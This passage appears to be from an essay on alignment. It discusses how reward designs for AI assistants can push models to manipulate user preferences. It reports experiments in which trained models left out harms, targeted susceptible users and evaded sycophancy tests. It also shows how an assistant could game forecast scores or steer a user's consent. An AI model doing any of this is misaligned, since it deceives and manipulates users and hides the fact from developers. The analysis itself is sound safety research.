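One of the experiments by Williams and colleagues resembles the slanted message. Simulated users asked a language model whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. Those who went ahead had a good experience, which could raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. In training, the model learned to leave out the harmful consequences, and far more users went ahead.

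Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic because many people would not enjoy the harmful choice. But their models learned to single out susceptible users in the therapy conversations described earlier, so a model might also target the people most likely to enjoy their first cigarette. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer could easily miss what they had learned.

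In this experiment, asking for a rating only after the person's experience made the incentive worse. Hindsight ratings worked for televisions because the buyer wanted the same resolution before and after the purchase.

### Which designs survive

Even when advice changes a person's preferences, a proper scoring rule still rewards honest forecasts of facts that don't depend on those preferences, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. But the rule leaves the assistant some freedom over which facts to mention. One accurate paragraph about a legal career may cover salaries and prestige, and another may cover working hours and colleagues. Both can get the same score but lead the person to want different things.

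The assistant's wording can also change what a person prefers, as when it describes a health policy in terms of lives saved rather than lives lost. Full disclosure requires the assistant to give her all the facts, but it can still choose how to word them.

Scoring the assistant on forecasts of the person's satisfaction is riskier, because the assistant can affect what it is forecasting. If she has a 60% chance of being satisfied, an honest forecast scores -0.24 on average under the quadratic rule. If the assistant first makes her so easy to please that the chance is 95%, the average score rises to about -0.05. The assistant therefore gains by making her more predictable, much as an adviser rewarded for accurate forecasts gained by recommending the treatment with the most predictable result.

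If a person's tastes change, an outcome share requires a decision about which tastes determine her utility. Hudson's method, in which she chooses from forecasts, uses her tastes when she chooses, while Oesterheld's method, in which she judges the outcome, uses the tastes she ends up with. If the forecasts themselves change her tastes, even Hudson's method can't use her original ones, because she chooses after seeing the forecasts.

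Hindsight ratings also use the person's later tastes, so they are close to final reward. But choosing can itself change those tastes. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, and the rejected option less, mostly when their initial preferences were weak. If this effect adds the same amount to the rating of every chosen option, the ratings still rank different purchases correctly, but they favour advice to buy something over advice to buy nothing.

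A developer who simulates outcomes could ask for two ratings, one from a simulated customer who has read the advice and one from a customer who has not. If both know all the facts about the outcome and still disagree, the advice has probably changed tastes as well as beliefs. This comparison would identify the cases in which someone has to decide whose rating should count.

### Change that both selves endorse

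ParetoUD permits some influence on preferences. Suppose an exercise programme is worth 0.6 to someone and staying at home is worth 0.5, but she would give up the programme unless she came to enjoy it. Encouragement makes her enjoy it, which raises its worth to 0.9 and leaves staying at home at 0.5. She is better off with the encouragement by both her old and her new tastes, so ParetoUD allows an assistant to help people change in ways they already want.

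The sample lesson fails this test because it leaves her 0.3 worse off by her initial tastes. The test also rules out anything that would leave her worse off by any set of tastes she could come to have, including those that only manipulation would produce. Suppose Bob would enjoy a statistics course as he is now, but would hate it if he became a conspiracy theorist. The assistant is then not allowed to offer the course, even if Bob would never have come across a conspiracy theory.

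### Taking influence out of the objective

An assistant may change a person's tastes even when it gains nothing from doing so. Under the initial reward objective, the assistant gets no credit for new tastes, but it still pushes Derek into a life that changes his. The constrained real-time reward objective prevents this by forbidding the assistant to move a person's tastes off the path they would have taken without it. This also rules out much of what teachers and therapists do, since people often go to them because they want to change.

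Nobody observes how a person's preferences would develop if the assistant did nothing, so the developer has to guess what "doing nothing" would mean. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues had to assume that a news site would show ordinary news by default, and they call that choice somewhat arbitrary. Choosing a default is even harder for an assistant that someone consults every day, because not answering would also affect what that person comes to want.

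Kanwal and Tran argue that no design is neutral, because every design makes some actions easier than others. They want developers to govern this influence rather than seek neutrality. In their view, developers should limit manipulation, and changes in a person's preferences should be coherent, rest on sound knowledge, leave her more capable and be changes she endorses on reflection. The slanted message would probably fail these tests and the sample lesson would probably pass. But someone persuaded to prefer product B may endorse that change on reflection, so the developer still has to specify whether she should judge it by her old preferences or her new ones.

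### Her own say over how she is influenced

People also have preferences about how their preferences change. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) calls these *preference-change preferences* and distinguishes permissible change from manipulation. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that a recommender system should learn these preferences. Preventing the system from ever changing users' preferences would be a mistake, because users often consent to the change.

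This approach can separate the two cases, which no weighting could. Before the advice, she could say that she welcomes sample lessons, even ones that might change what she wants to study, but doesn't want messages that leave out facts to make her like a product. Her answer is about how she is influenced, which the utilities of A, B and the course don't include. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't express such preferences directly, and suggest letting reward functions assign a value to the change from one set of tastes to another.

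But these preferences can change too. Bob the conspiracy theorist wants the system to keep showing him conspiracy theories. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. One reason to follow her first instruction is that it was about how to treat the second. But a rule that always favours the earlier instruction would bind her even after she has thought it over and changed her mind.

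Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into passing wants, practical goals, identity and lasting values, which may help here. If Alice is only hungry, her request is a passing want that conflicts with a longer-term commitment, and the assistant has a reason to remind her of that commitment. If she has come to think that dieting makes her miserable, the commitment itself has changed. The assistant could ask her which is the case, though the way it asks may influence her answer.

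Her consent also can't protect her if the assistant is rewarded for getting it. An assistant rewarded according to her later utility gains 0.5 if she agrees to the slanted message, so it has an incentive to talk her into agreeing. To remove that incentive, the developer would have to make the assistant's reward the same whether she agrees or refuses.
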